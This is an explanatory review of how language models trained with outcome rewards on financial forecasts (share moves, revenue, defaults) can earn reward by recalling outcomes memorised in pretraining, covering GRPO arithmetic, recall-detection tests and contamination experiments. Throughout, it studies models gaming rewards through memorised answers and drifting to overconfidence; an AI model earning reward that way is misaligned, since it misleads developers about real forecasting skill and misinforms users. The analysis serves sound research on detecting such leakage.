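# Look-ahead bias and temporal leakage when rewarding language models on financial outcomes

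## Outcome rewards in finance and the problem of known answers

Look-ahead bias is the inflation of a forecasting score that occurs when the forecaster had information from after the forecast date. In ordinary financial work, the cause is usually a data error, such as including a fourth-quarter figure in a regression meant to predict the third quarter. Large language models add a cause that inspecting the data will not reveal, because the text they were trained on often includes news from the period they are later tested on. Developers have begun training these models on financial outcomes, rewarding them when they correctly forecast a share price or a company's revenue. A model whose training text already reported the outcome can earn that reward without forecasting anything.

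In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whether Kodak's stock had closed up or down on 29 July 2020. The day before, Kodak had announced a 765 million dollar loan from a US government lender to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and on the 29th its stock traded up roughly 318%. The prompt gave the company's name, its ticker and the date, but no headline or mention of a loan, and it allowed "unknown" as an answer. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up" and less than 0.00001 to each of the alternatives.

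Kodak is an extreme case, and most trading days leave no such trace. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked a different model for past share prices and found memorization more pronounced for prominent stocks and recent periods. The Kodak case still illustrates the difficulty, because Llama may correctly predict the stock's next move from the original headline whether or not it can judge what a government loan is worth to an old film company.

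### Pretraining, rollouts and scores

A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Each prediction adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The text very probably includes Kodak's loan announcement, the next day's reports of the surge in its share price and months of commentary, so the model learns to link the announcement with what followed, even though nobody put the share price there for that purpose. Llama-3.3-70B's training cutoff, the date after which no text entered its training data, is December 2023, almost three and a half years after the announcement.

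Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses scores to train the model. The developer poses a question, and the model produces several complete attempts, or rollouts, each typically with some written reasoning and a final forecast. A formula scores each rollout, and an update to the parameters then makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable and those of low-scoring ones less so. An outcome reward is a score computed from what later happened, such as a stock's return, a line in a company's accounts, or a borrower's default. It takes little effort to compute because nobody has to grade the reasoning, but for the same reason it does not measure how the model reached its forecast.

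For yes-or-no questions, a common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. *Do Your Own Research* (2026), which trains a model on questions from a prediction market, uses 1 − (*p* − *y*)² as the reward, so the same forecast receives 0.91 or 0.51. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability that its information supports. If an event has a 60% chance, always answering 0.6 gives an average Brier score of 0.24, and always answering 0.9 gives 0.33. However, strict propriety does not prevent a forecaster from being rewarded for remembering the outcome. If it already has *y*, the truthful probability is 0 or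 1, and stating it receives the maximum reward of 1.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used way to turn such scores into updates. It compares the rollouts on one question with each other. From each reward it subtracts the mean of the group, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose four rollouts forecast 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the event happens. Under the reward above, they earn 0.75, 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99. The mean is 0.8725 and the standard deviation about 0.088, which gives the rollouts advantages of −1.39, −0.37, +0.42 and +1.33. The update pushes the model away from the first two forecasts and towards the last two, more strongly towards 0.9 than 0.7.

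Perhaps the evidence only supported 0.6. One outcome cannot settle that, so the method relies on other questions, where a confident forecast fails and training pushes the model away from confidence. This correction is imperfect even without leakage. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases the estimate. GRPO also learns only from differences within the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero. A question like Kodak's would therefore teach the model almost nothing if every rollout gave the same remembered answer, and could cause trouble only if some rollouts disagreed.

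### Outcome rewards in use

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to read a file on one stock on one day (prices, news, accounts, analyst ratings, economic figures) and to end with one of five decisions, from strong sell to strong buy. The labelling procedure derives the correct decision from the share price. It smooths the price, takes its return over 3, 7 and 15 days, and divides each return by its own recent volatility, so that a given move counts for more in a less volatile stock. It then adds the three results, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top 15% of these sums are labelled "strong buy", the next 32% "buy", then 38% "hold", 12% "sell" and the bottom 3% "strong sell". A matrix scores the model's decision against this label.

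| Model's decision | Label: strong sell | Sell | Hold | Buy | Strong buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sell | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −2.25 |
| Sell | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −2.00 |
| Hold | −1.50 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Buy | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Strong buy | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

An answer without a readable decision gets −1.5. The full reward also includes points for a well-organized analysis and for quoted evidence. GRPO is used to train the model on this reward.

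Anyone copying the reward should know about two faults in the published description. The text describes heavier penalties for false optimism, but the printed matrix gives a penalty of 2.25 for a strong sell before a strong rise and only 2.00 for a strong buy before a strong fall. More seriously, the text describes forward returns, but the printed algorithm subtracts the smoothed price of 3, 7 or 15 days earlier from today's. It would therefore label the recent past, most of which is already in the prompt, and the score would not be an outcome reward. Xiao and colleagues clearly meant forward returns.

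Raw returns also make almost any "buy" look good in a rising market. An earlier version of the system, Trading-R0, therefore scored decisions using the stock's return minus the market's, but it mixed this with formatting points from the start and training was unstable. *FinSMART* (2026), a model that judges the sentiment of financial news, similarly subtracts the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. It gives a reward only if the predicted direction is right and the excess return passes a threshold.

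Other rewards depend on the size of the forecast move as well as its direction. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set-up in which the model forecasts a percentage move. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero. One in the right direction scores twice the smaller of the predicted and actual moves, divided by their sum. If the price rises 5%, a forecast of +3% scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 5), or 0.75, and a forecast of +0.5% scores about 0.18.

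*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative Brier score to reward forecasts about companies' revenue, costs, margins and other disclosed risks. The questions are settled from each company's later filings with the US securities regulator. For a loan, *y* would be 1 if the borrower defaulted within, say, a year, and the reward would again be 1 − (*p* − *y*)². Language models already forecast defaults, as in *LendNova* (2026), so adding this reward would require only a small change.

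Memory will probably help more in some of these cases than in others, because the bankruptcy of a large bond issuer gets far more press coverage than a household's missed car payments. Company accounts are closer to the bankruptcy in this respect. When Gao and colleagues asked Llama about Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2020, with no other information in the prompt, it gave a probability of about 0.97 that spending had increased. Spending had risen from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets.

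### The three dates and the two leaks

Whether a question can leak depends on the order of three dates. The as-of date is the historical date from which the model is to forecast, and the model should know nothing that happened after it. The outcome date is the day the answer became known. The training cutoff is the date the model's training data ends. For a forecast made from the Kodak headline, these dates are 28 July 2020, 29 July 2020 and December 2023.

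When the outcome comes well before the model's training cutoff, the training text can contain the answer. If the cutoff falls between the as-of date and the outcome, the text can still contain information that was unavailable on the as-of date. For example, a model with a cutoff in May, asked as of January to forecast a company's results in June, cannot have seen those results, but it may well have seen the first-quarter figures, which a forecaster in January did not have. Pretraining can't leak later information only if the as-of date falls after the cutoff.

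Temporal leakage is any flow of information from after the as-of date into the forecast. Leakage through the model's parameters is called recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues define look-ahead bias by comparing two sets of parameters. The parameters θ result from training on all the text, and θₜ are those that the same training would have produced from text up to the as-of date *t*. A forecast free of look-ahead bias is the answer θₜ would give to the question. Researchers observe only the answer from θ, and look-ahead bias is present when the two answers differ.

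Their example is a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call its tone optimistic, while one trained on text that covers the 2008 crash might call it negative. The article is a legitimate input in both cases, and the contamination is in the model that processes it. Recall in this sense includes more than remembering a number, since it is enough for the model to have learned how the period ended.

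Context leakage comes from outside the model's parameters, through the prompt, retrieved documents, tools or the choice of questions. A search can return the answer to a question that has already resolved, so *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting models, instructs its query writer not to search for things like the announcement of the Federal Reserve's September 2025 rate decision. Worked examples can also leak future information. Guo and colleagues let a teacher model see the realized return while it wrote 4,420 demonstrations for their model to imitate, and then had to remove 512 of them (11.6%) for this reason.

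Leakage through the choice of questions is easier to overlook. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if the evidence available on the day supported the move that followed, which they could tell only by looking at the move. This selection raises the score of even a simple momentum rule, which cannot have memorized any outcomes. To their credit, they report that in their last test period the rule scores 42.48 on the selected tasks and 28.33 on all the candidates.

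Developers can control context leakage by dating inputs carefully, and most of the assurances in these papers concern this kind of leakage. Xiao and colleagues say their backtest eliminates look-ahead bias because each trade uses only information available up to that day. Turtel and colleagues say hiding later information preserves the conditions of real forecasting even when training uses events that have already resolved. Both claims cover only what goes into the prompt, not what Qwen3, the model family both teams built on, may have learned before its release in April 2025. Trading-R1's data run from January 2024 to May 2025, so most of the period they cover came before that release.

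Detecting recall requires a different check, which asks the model for the answer without giving it the evidence, as in the Kodak query. *FinCutBench* (2026) asks a model the same quarterly earnings questions once from memory and once as a forecast from the previous four quarters' accounts and the company's guidance.

### Why developers train on old outcomes

Despite these problems, researchers train on the past because it supplies many examples. Trading-R1 covers 14 stocks and funds over about 354 trading days, which gives close to 5,000 combinations. With about twenty versions of the file for each combination, that makes 100,000 training examples. Guo and colleagues draw 3,807 tasks from the years 2011 to 2023. These outcomes are already on record, so each rollout can be scored as soon as it ends.

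Developers who use new outcomes as rewards have to wait for them. The longest forecasts in Guo and colleagues' set-up cover 126 trading days, or half a year. Some of Turtel and colleagues' questions opened in November 2024 and closed at the end of June 2025, and loans can take years to default. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of scores, preferably for rollouts from the current model, but a reward that arrives after six months applies to a version that training has already replaced. Some developers accept the wait and choose questions that resolve quickly, as *FutureWorld* (2026) did when it trained a model for eight consecutive days on events as they resolved.

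There is also a good statistical reason to use a long history. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their data, which cover large companies in the rising market of 2024 and 2025, gave the model a structural bias towards buying, and they suggest longer historical data as part of the remedy. But the further back the data go, the more of the outcomes fall before the model's training cutoff, so the model may already know them.

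Leakage affects tests and training differently. Guo and colleagues begin their test on 1 May 2025, two days after the release of Qwen3, so the model's pretraining cannot have included the test outcomes. Their last training outcome dates from 29 December 2023, sixteen months before that release, so pretraining may have included any of the training outcomes. Leakage in a test inflates the score but leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who doubts the score can rerun the test on later dates. When leakage inflates a training reward, the update also moves the model's parameters towards whatever produced the winning forecast. A clean test can then measure the trained model, but it cannot recover the model that rewards without leakage would have produced.

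## How a remembered outcome earns reward and changes the model

### What recall adds to the score

Recall is often partial. The training text may have left only a trace of an outcome, enough to move the forecast some of the way towards it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, offer a simple working model of this, in which the forecast *f* is a weighted average of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *y*:

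*f* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

The honest forecast is the one the model would make from legitimately available information alone. The weight *w* is 0 when the model recalls nothing and 1 when it recalls the outcome fully. The remaining error, *f* − *y*, equals (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*). If *b* is the squared error of the honest forecast, recall therefore cuts it to (1 − *w*)²*b*, and the saving is

*b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

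Suppose the honest forecast is 0.6 and the event happens, so the squared error *b* is 0.16. With *w* at 0.5, the forecast becomes 0.8 and the squared error falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. A *w* of 0.3 removes 51% of the error. Increasing *w* reduces the error most when the memory is weak. Going from 0 to 0.1 removes 19% of the original error, while going from 0.9 to 1 removes 1%.

Recalling an outcome reduces squared error more, on average, when the outcome was more uncertain. If a forecaster is calibrated, events given a probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't, so the average is *p*(1 − *p*). Full recall removes all of this error. The average reduction is largest, at 0.25, when the forecast without recall would be 50%, and it falls to 0.0475 when that forecast would be 95%.

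Short-term share price moves are close to coin tosses, so skill improves a forecast's score far less than remembering the outcome does. Suppose an analyst can tell that a share has a 55% chance of rising tomorrow when everyone else says 50%. Stating 0.55 instead of 0.5 improves the average Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Remembering which way the share went improves it by a further 0.2475, ninety-nine times as much. A recall weight of about 0.005 would improve the score as much as the analyst's skill does.

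For loans, by contrast, nearly all of the gain from recall comes from the few borrowers who defaulted. If the honest probability of default is 5%, full recall gains only 0.0475 per loan on average, but it gains 0.9025 on a loan that defaulted and 0.0025 on one that was repaid.

The formula holds only for the Brier score. Under the decision matrix that Xiao and colleagues used for Trading-R1, a slight memory of the outcome has no effect on the score if it leaves the decision unchanged. If it changes the decision from "sell" to "strong buy" before a strong rise, the score goes from −2.00 to 1.00. The working model also excludes misleading memories, such as when a language model remembers that a company had an excellent year but not that its shares fell.

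To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie continued training two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open-weight model, on 95 million tokens that included news-style documents about resolved forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, so that it would memorize them, and the other's left them out. The number of documents per question varied at random from 0 to 64 across 988 questions. For questions with no documents, the two copies scored almost the same. A single document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063.

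They then estimated *w* from how far the first copy's probabilities had moved, and compared the predicted savings with the measured ones in five groups of questions sorted by difficulty. The prediction fell within the confidence interval in four groups at 16 documents and in three at 64. It was furthest off on the hardest questions, where the other copy's forecasts were furthest from the outcomes. Recall saved the most there, 0.128 compared with 0.010 on the easiest questions, but *w* had dropped from about 0.5 to 0.16. On the evidence of this one model, the formula is better read as an upper limit for surprising outcomes.

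### One GRPO update

GRPO turns the extra reward from recalling an outcome into parameter updates by comparing rollouts on the same question. Because the model samples its text, the reasoning in one rollout may bring up the outcome while the reasoning in another doesn't.

Suppose that six of eight rollouts reason from the evidence and forecast 0.6, the other two recall the outcome and forecast 0.98, and the event happens. With 1 − (*p* − *y*)² as the reward, the evidence-based rollouts earn 0.84 and the recalling ones 0.9996. The mean is 0.8799 and the standard deviation 0.0691, so each recalling rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each evidence-based one about −0.58. The update therefore makes the model less likely to produce the six evidence-based analyses, even though nothing was wrong with them.

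When there are only two levels of reward, the gap between them cancels out of the advantages. If a share *k* of the rollouts recall the outcome, the standard deviation is the gap multiplied by √(*k*(1 − *k*)), and the advantages are +√((1 − *k*)/*k*) for recall and −√(*k*/(1 − *k*)) for honest reasoning. If the honest rollouts had forecast 0.9, recall would have added 0.0096 to the reward instead of 0.1596, but the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

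| Rollouts that recall, out of eight | Advantage of each recalling rollout | Advantage of each honest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

As more rollouts recall the outcome, the update reinforces each of them less and penalizes each of the rollouts that don't recall it more. Once all eight recall it, the question no longer changes the model. The total push towards recall is greatest when half the rollouts recall the outcome, so outcomes that the model recalls about half the time change it more than a case like Kodak, which it may get right every time. A developer would see the average reward climb and level off, much as it would if the model had learned to forecast.

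Recall also shrinks the differences in advantage between honest rollouts. If the six honest forecasts are 0.5, 0.55, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, the last two would have advantages of +0.80 and +1.43 in a group of their own. With two recalling rollouts in the group, these fall to +0.01 and +0.40.

Recall also weakens the usual correction for overconfidence, which comes from other questions where a confident forecast fails. A model that remembers the outcome forecasts 0.98 when the event happened and 0.02 when it did not, so the training set may contain hardly any confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

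Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, for reasons unrelated to memory. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on prediction-market questions and worked out what the division does. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the expected direction of the update. Dividing by the standard deviation in effect divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

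If a yes-or-no question has a true probability of 0.6 and many rollouts cluster closely around 0.6, the reward spreads under "yes" and "no" are in the ratio 0.4 to 0.6, and the effective target becomes 0.69. Once the model moves to 0.69, the target rises to 0.77. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* describes this drift towards overconfidence, which can happen without leakage. Ye and colleagues point out that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast. In their experiments, dividing by the spread worsened Brier scores but barely changed how often the model's top-rated outcome was right, so a developer who checks only whether forecasts get the direction right could miss the problem.

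Recall is still rewarded without the division, but the size of the advantage once again depends on how much recall improves the score. In the example above, the advantages become +0.12 and −0.04. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, they would be +0.007 and −0.002. The update therefore concentrates on outcomes that were hard to foresee. Ye and colleagues' argument for the method also assumes that the model gets no information about the outcome beyond the dated evidence. That was reasonable in their case, because all their training events came after the model's release, but the assumption fails when the model can recall outcomes.

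### What the model may learn

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. When that advantage is positive, the sentence recalling a share price surge, the preceding paragraph on profit margins and the final answer of 0.98 all become more likely. This calculation does not determine which of these changes will carry over to a question about next year.

The model might only get better at recalling outcomes it has memorized. That would raise its score on the training period but not on later dates, for which it has no outcomes to recall. In the position paper *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that training on questions the model can answer from memory improves neither search nor reasoning, because the model can earn the reward without either.

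More harmfully, the model may keep making extreme forecasts about events whose outcomes it does not remember. If events with a 60% chance receive a forecast of 0.98, the average Brier score is 0.24 + 0.38², or about 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time. Lee and colleagues argue that forecasting is especially exposed to this problem because a model can answer 0 or 1 without sound reasoning, while in mathematics or programming it can hardly reach the right answer without sound intermediate steps. They recommend stopping training early and scoring the reasoning as well as the outcome.

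Whether extreme forecasts spread probably depends on how well the model distinguishes questions it remembers from questions it doesn't. A model could in principle be certain about 2020 and cautious about 2027, but the planted memories give some reason to doubt that it would be. In Zhang and Stadie's documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", and the copy trained on them came to lean towards "no" in general, which lowered its scores on later questions. This shows that remembered outcomes can affect forecasts on other questions, though the copy learned them through further pretraining on text, and rewards may not have the same effect.

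Training may teach some real skill. Many outcomes in a historical data set will have left little or no trace in the model, and on those the reward favours whichever rollout made better use of the evidence. Lee and colleagues propose choosing such questions deliberately, for example by asking which of two similar companies did better on some measure, since a model may have stored both results but not the comparison. They cite Wen and colleagues, who trained a model on 7,000 pairs of research ideas to predict which would do better on a benchmark. The model then predicted correctly on 77% of 1,500 pairs from after its cutoff. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that models fine-tuned on such comparisons matched or beat much larger ones on entries from 2024 onwards, after the December 2023 cutoff of one of the models,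 Llama 3.1.

This is decent evidence that training on old outcomes can teach something useful when recall is weak. Lee and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the benefit extends to forecasting in general. To show that recall is weak, both studies rely partly on untrained models doing poorly at the comparisons, but a memory too faint to raise a score before reinforcement learning can still affect it afterwards.

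### Experiments on contaminated mathematics benchmarks

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) demonstrated this with mathematics and programming tests. They continued pretraining four small models, of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions. By the end of pretraining, the contaminated and clean versions scored about the same. The researchers then applied GRPO, using only questions that were not in the tests, and the contaminated versions scored more than two percentage points higher than the clean ones.

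GRPO also raised the contaminated versions' scores on two tests that had not leaked, though by less. Imitation training, in which the model copies worked solutions, raised scores only on the leaked tests. The gain on unleaked tests is the best evidence here that a leak can lead to real skill, but I would not give it much weight, because one of those tests, GSMPlus, consists of edited copies of the leaked questions. Kocyigit and Yildirim also suspect that the contaminated versions benefited from good text in exactly the format of the test. Their error bars leave out variation between training runs.

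Kocyigit and Yildirim planted the test questions and kept the training questions clean, whereas in finance the main problem is leaked training outcomes. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers a closer case, in which a model was rewarded on the test questions themselves. After short training, its scores did not differ significantly from those of a model rewarded on clean questions. Imitation training on the test questions, by contrast, inflated scores by an average of 8.82 percentage points across six benchmarks. A few updates on leaked questions may therefore do little measurable harm, although this result does not extend to long training runs.

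Another group of studies starts from a finding by Shao and colleagues, who improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, by training it with random rewards. Such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the model remembered the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, Qwen's rate fell to zero.

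Wu and colleagues then built a set of randomly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers could not have been in the pretraining text. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, beyond the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results fit their explanation, but leakage is not the only difference between the two experiments, since the arithmetic problems are also of another kind and earn partial credit for near misses. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format, in which the untrained model did unusually badly.

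They trace the rest to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, here to 20% either way. Clipping keeps a token with a probability of 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes in the two directions roughly cancel. A token at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so only the lower limit applies and the token tends to drift upwards. Memorized answers consist largely of high-probability tokens. If this is right, GRPO can strengthen a memory even when the reward is unrelated to it.

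Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memory inside the same Qwen model. During training with incorrect rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. The two did not diverge in this way in Llama. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They took questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, and restored part of those layers to their earlier state. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions and from 88% to 72% on a second contaminated set, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench.

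These results are good evidence that training strengthened a route to stored answers, but they don't show that memory accounts for most of the gain. The MATH-500 questions in this test were chosen because the untrained model had got them wrong, yet it scored 78% on them, which suggests that chance variation affected the selection. In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues suppressed the relevant neurons only when a detector flagged a question as remembered. This removed 19 of the 128 newly correct answers.

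Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, dispute that random rewards work only through leaked answers. They took publicly released checkpoints from successive points in the training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained them on synthetic arithmetic problems. The checkpoint from the end of general pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy. Correct rewards raised this by 79.5 percentage points, and random rewards by only 4.3. A checkpoint from shortly into the next stage, which used more curated and task-focused text, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average.

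Luck played a large part in that average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain, and across twelve checkpoints from this stage the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint still improved more. When they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

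The synthetic problems rule out stored answers as the explanation in these experiments, but not for Qwen on MATH-500, where there is direct evidence of memorization. Mao and colleagues show that a jump in score under an uninformative reward is not enough to diagnose recall, because training can also bring out methods that the model had learned but rarely used.

### From mathematics to financial outcomes

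The most important difference between maths and finance is that a maths problem determines its answer. A model that remembers the answer is 7 reaches the same answer as a model that works it out, so reinforcing the first may also reinforce steps that the second would need. In finance, the evidence may support a probability of only 0.6 even though the model remembers that the event happened. A rollout that argues from that evidence to 0.98 overstates the strength of the evidence. The spillover into real skill that Kocyigit and Yildirim observed is therefore less likely with share prices. It may be more likely with questions that the evidence nearly settles, such as whether a company with a long order book will report higher revenue.

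The rewards also differ. In the random-reward experiments, models recalled memorised answers even though the reward did not favour recall, whereas an outcome reward in finance favours it on every question where recall beats the honest forecast. Financial training could therefore plausibly strengthen recall at least as readily, provided the model has something to recall. That condition may be harder to meet in finance, because public maths problems appear on the web word for word, often with solutions, while a mid-sized company's quarterly margin may appear in only a few documents. Zhang and Stadie's result for a single document suggests that a few can be enough, though they planted theirs late in training, when there was less later text to weaken the model's memory.

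Noise in financial outcomes only loosely resembles the random reward used by Mao and colleagues, who tossed a separate coin to decide each rollout's reward. All rollouts on a financial question are scored against the same share price move, so those that forecast the right direction are rewarded together. One surprising day can therefore push the model consistently towards whatever those rollouts had in common. Averaging over many questions should cancel much of this effect, but not the part that comes from recall.

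No published experiment appears to have tested the financial case directly by training one model on outcomes it remembers and an otherwise identical model on outcomes it has never seen, then comparing them on later dates. Guo and colleagues trained only on outcomes from before Qwen3's release, so their clean test lacks this comparison. Zhang and Stadie's two copies would be a natural starting point, since they differ only in whether their text stated the outcomes. Giving both copies the same reinforcement learning on the planted questions, then testing them on later questions, would show how much of the change came from memory.

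## Testing whether a model remembers an outcome

### Asking for the value

The simplest test of whether a model can recall an outcome is to give it a name and a date and ask. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. They asked for precise answers to questions such as what the S&P 500 closed at on a given day, along with a confidence between 0 and 100. They also asked about dates after the cutoff, when the model could only guess.

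| Quantity | Average error before the cutoff | After | Direction of change right before the cutoff | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 83% | 31% |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 93% | 56% |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% | 81% | 46% |
| Meta, month-end price | 0.37% | 29.60% | 99% | 50% |
| Apple, month-end price | 36.44% | 15.46% | 73% | 30% |
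| Largest fifth of companies, from 2014 | 3.16% | 27.32% | 80% | 46% |
| Smallest fifth of companies, from 2014 | 15.24% | 97.83% | 49% | 30% |

Some of the samples after the cutoff are tiny (5 months for Meta, 11 for Apple), but the S&P 500 comparison has 292 days after the cutoff and 8,488 before it.

Recall was better for large companies and recent dates. For monthly changes in US payrolls, GPT-4o's average error was 66% over the whole period from 1990 but 0.00% over the ten years before the cutoff. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more text word for word when the model is larger, the passage appears more often in the training data, or the prompt is longer. Large companies' prices appear in more documents, which probably explains much of the difference between companies.

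Apple seems to be an exception, since the error was larger before the cutoff than after it. Share splits may partly explain this. Apple has split its shares several times since 1990 and Meta never has, and price histories usually adjust old prices for later splits. A model that learned the adjusted prices would give answers well below the prices quoted at the time, and GPT-4o's answers for Apple were on average 35% too low.

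A model can also remember the direction of a move without remembering its size. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the S&P 500's monthly returns, its average error was about the same before the cutoff (3.36 points) as after it (3.20). But it got the direction right in 85% of months before the cutoff and in only 5 of 12 afterwards. For the smallest companies, by contrast, its prices were much closer before the cutoff, but it did no better than chance on direction. A recall test for a reward therefore has to measure recall of the quantity that the reward uses.

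Adding context to the question makes the results harder to interpret. When given the previous two months' prices, GPT-4o got the direction right about 74% to 76% of the time in every size group before the cutoff. Its accuracy after the cutoff was similar, at 72% to 76%, so recall is unlikely to explain either figure.

### Lookahead propensity

Gao and colleagues turned the direct question into a measure that can be computed for every case in a data set. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the query from the Kodak example for each company and date, telling it to use only what it recalls about that date and to answer with one word.

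Before a model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of the three permitted answers at that point, and define lookahead propensity, or LAP, as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the probabilities are 0.6 for "up", 0.1 for "down" and 0.3 for "unknown", LAP is 0.7. LAP measures how likely the model is to answer "up" or "down" rather than "unknown", whether or not that answer matches what the share actually did.

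They computed LAP for 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023, each time asking about the trading day after the headline. LAP averaged 0.41. It was close to zero in about 42% of cases and at least 0.95 in about 23%. In 2020 the average reached 0.88. In 2024, after Llama's cutoff, LAP never exceeded 0.0001.

To check whether the committed answers contain information, Gao and colleagues regressed the next day's return on P(up) − P(down). In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a fully confident "up" went with a return about 0.31 percentage points higher (t = 3.59). In the other half, they found no detectable relationship. The model therefore remembers something, but less than its confidence suggests. Half of all returns were below −1.0% or above +1.1%, so a model that remembered the direction every time would have produced a much larger coefficient. Many of the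 high LAP values must therefore be confident guesses, which means Kodak is not a typical case.

The fall in LAP after the cutoff is good evidence that the measure depends on the model's training data. It is weaker evidence that the model remembers particular days, because a model may also answer "unknown" when it recognizes that a date is later than its training text.

### From recall to contaminated forecasts

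A model could remember an outcome and still forecast from the headline alone. To test whether the memory enters the forecast, Gao and colleagues write the forecast as

forecast = *μ* + *γLε*

Here *μ* is the honest forecast and *ε* is the surprise, the part of the outcome that could not have been predicted from the evidence. *L* is how strongly the model remembers the case, which they measure with LAP, and *γ* is the share of that memory that reaches the forecast. Since the outcome equals *μ* + *ε*, this formula gives the same weighted average of honest forecast and outcome that Zhang and Stadie use, with *w* = *γL*.

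If *γ* is zero, forecasts should be equally informative about remembered and forgotten cases. If it is positive, forecasts of remembered cases contain part of the surprise, so outcomes should follow them more closely. The regression tests for this by including the product of forecast and LAP:

return = *φ* × forecast + *η* × LAP + *δ* × (forecast × LAP) + company and date effects + error

A positive *δ* means that the forecast predicts returns better when LAP is higher, which is the sign of contamination.

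The forecast here is Llama's reading of the headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Without LAP in the regression, a one-step increase in this reading predicts a next-day return 0.209 percentage points higher. With LAP included, the effect is 0.141 points when LAP is 0 and 0.303 points when it is 1, a difference (*δ*) of 0.162 points (t = 3.64). A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP adds 0.067 points to the effect, about 32% of the original 0.209. Adding the model's confidence in its headline reading to the regression barely changes *δ*, so LAP does not just measure confidence.

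They repeated the test by having Llama forecast capital spending two quarters ahead from 106,994 earnings calls from 2006 to 2020. Recall was much rarer, with LAP above 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised the forecast's effect by about 12% (t = 2.01, just above the usual threshold for significance).

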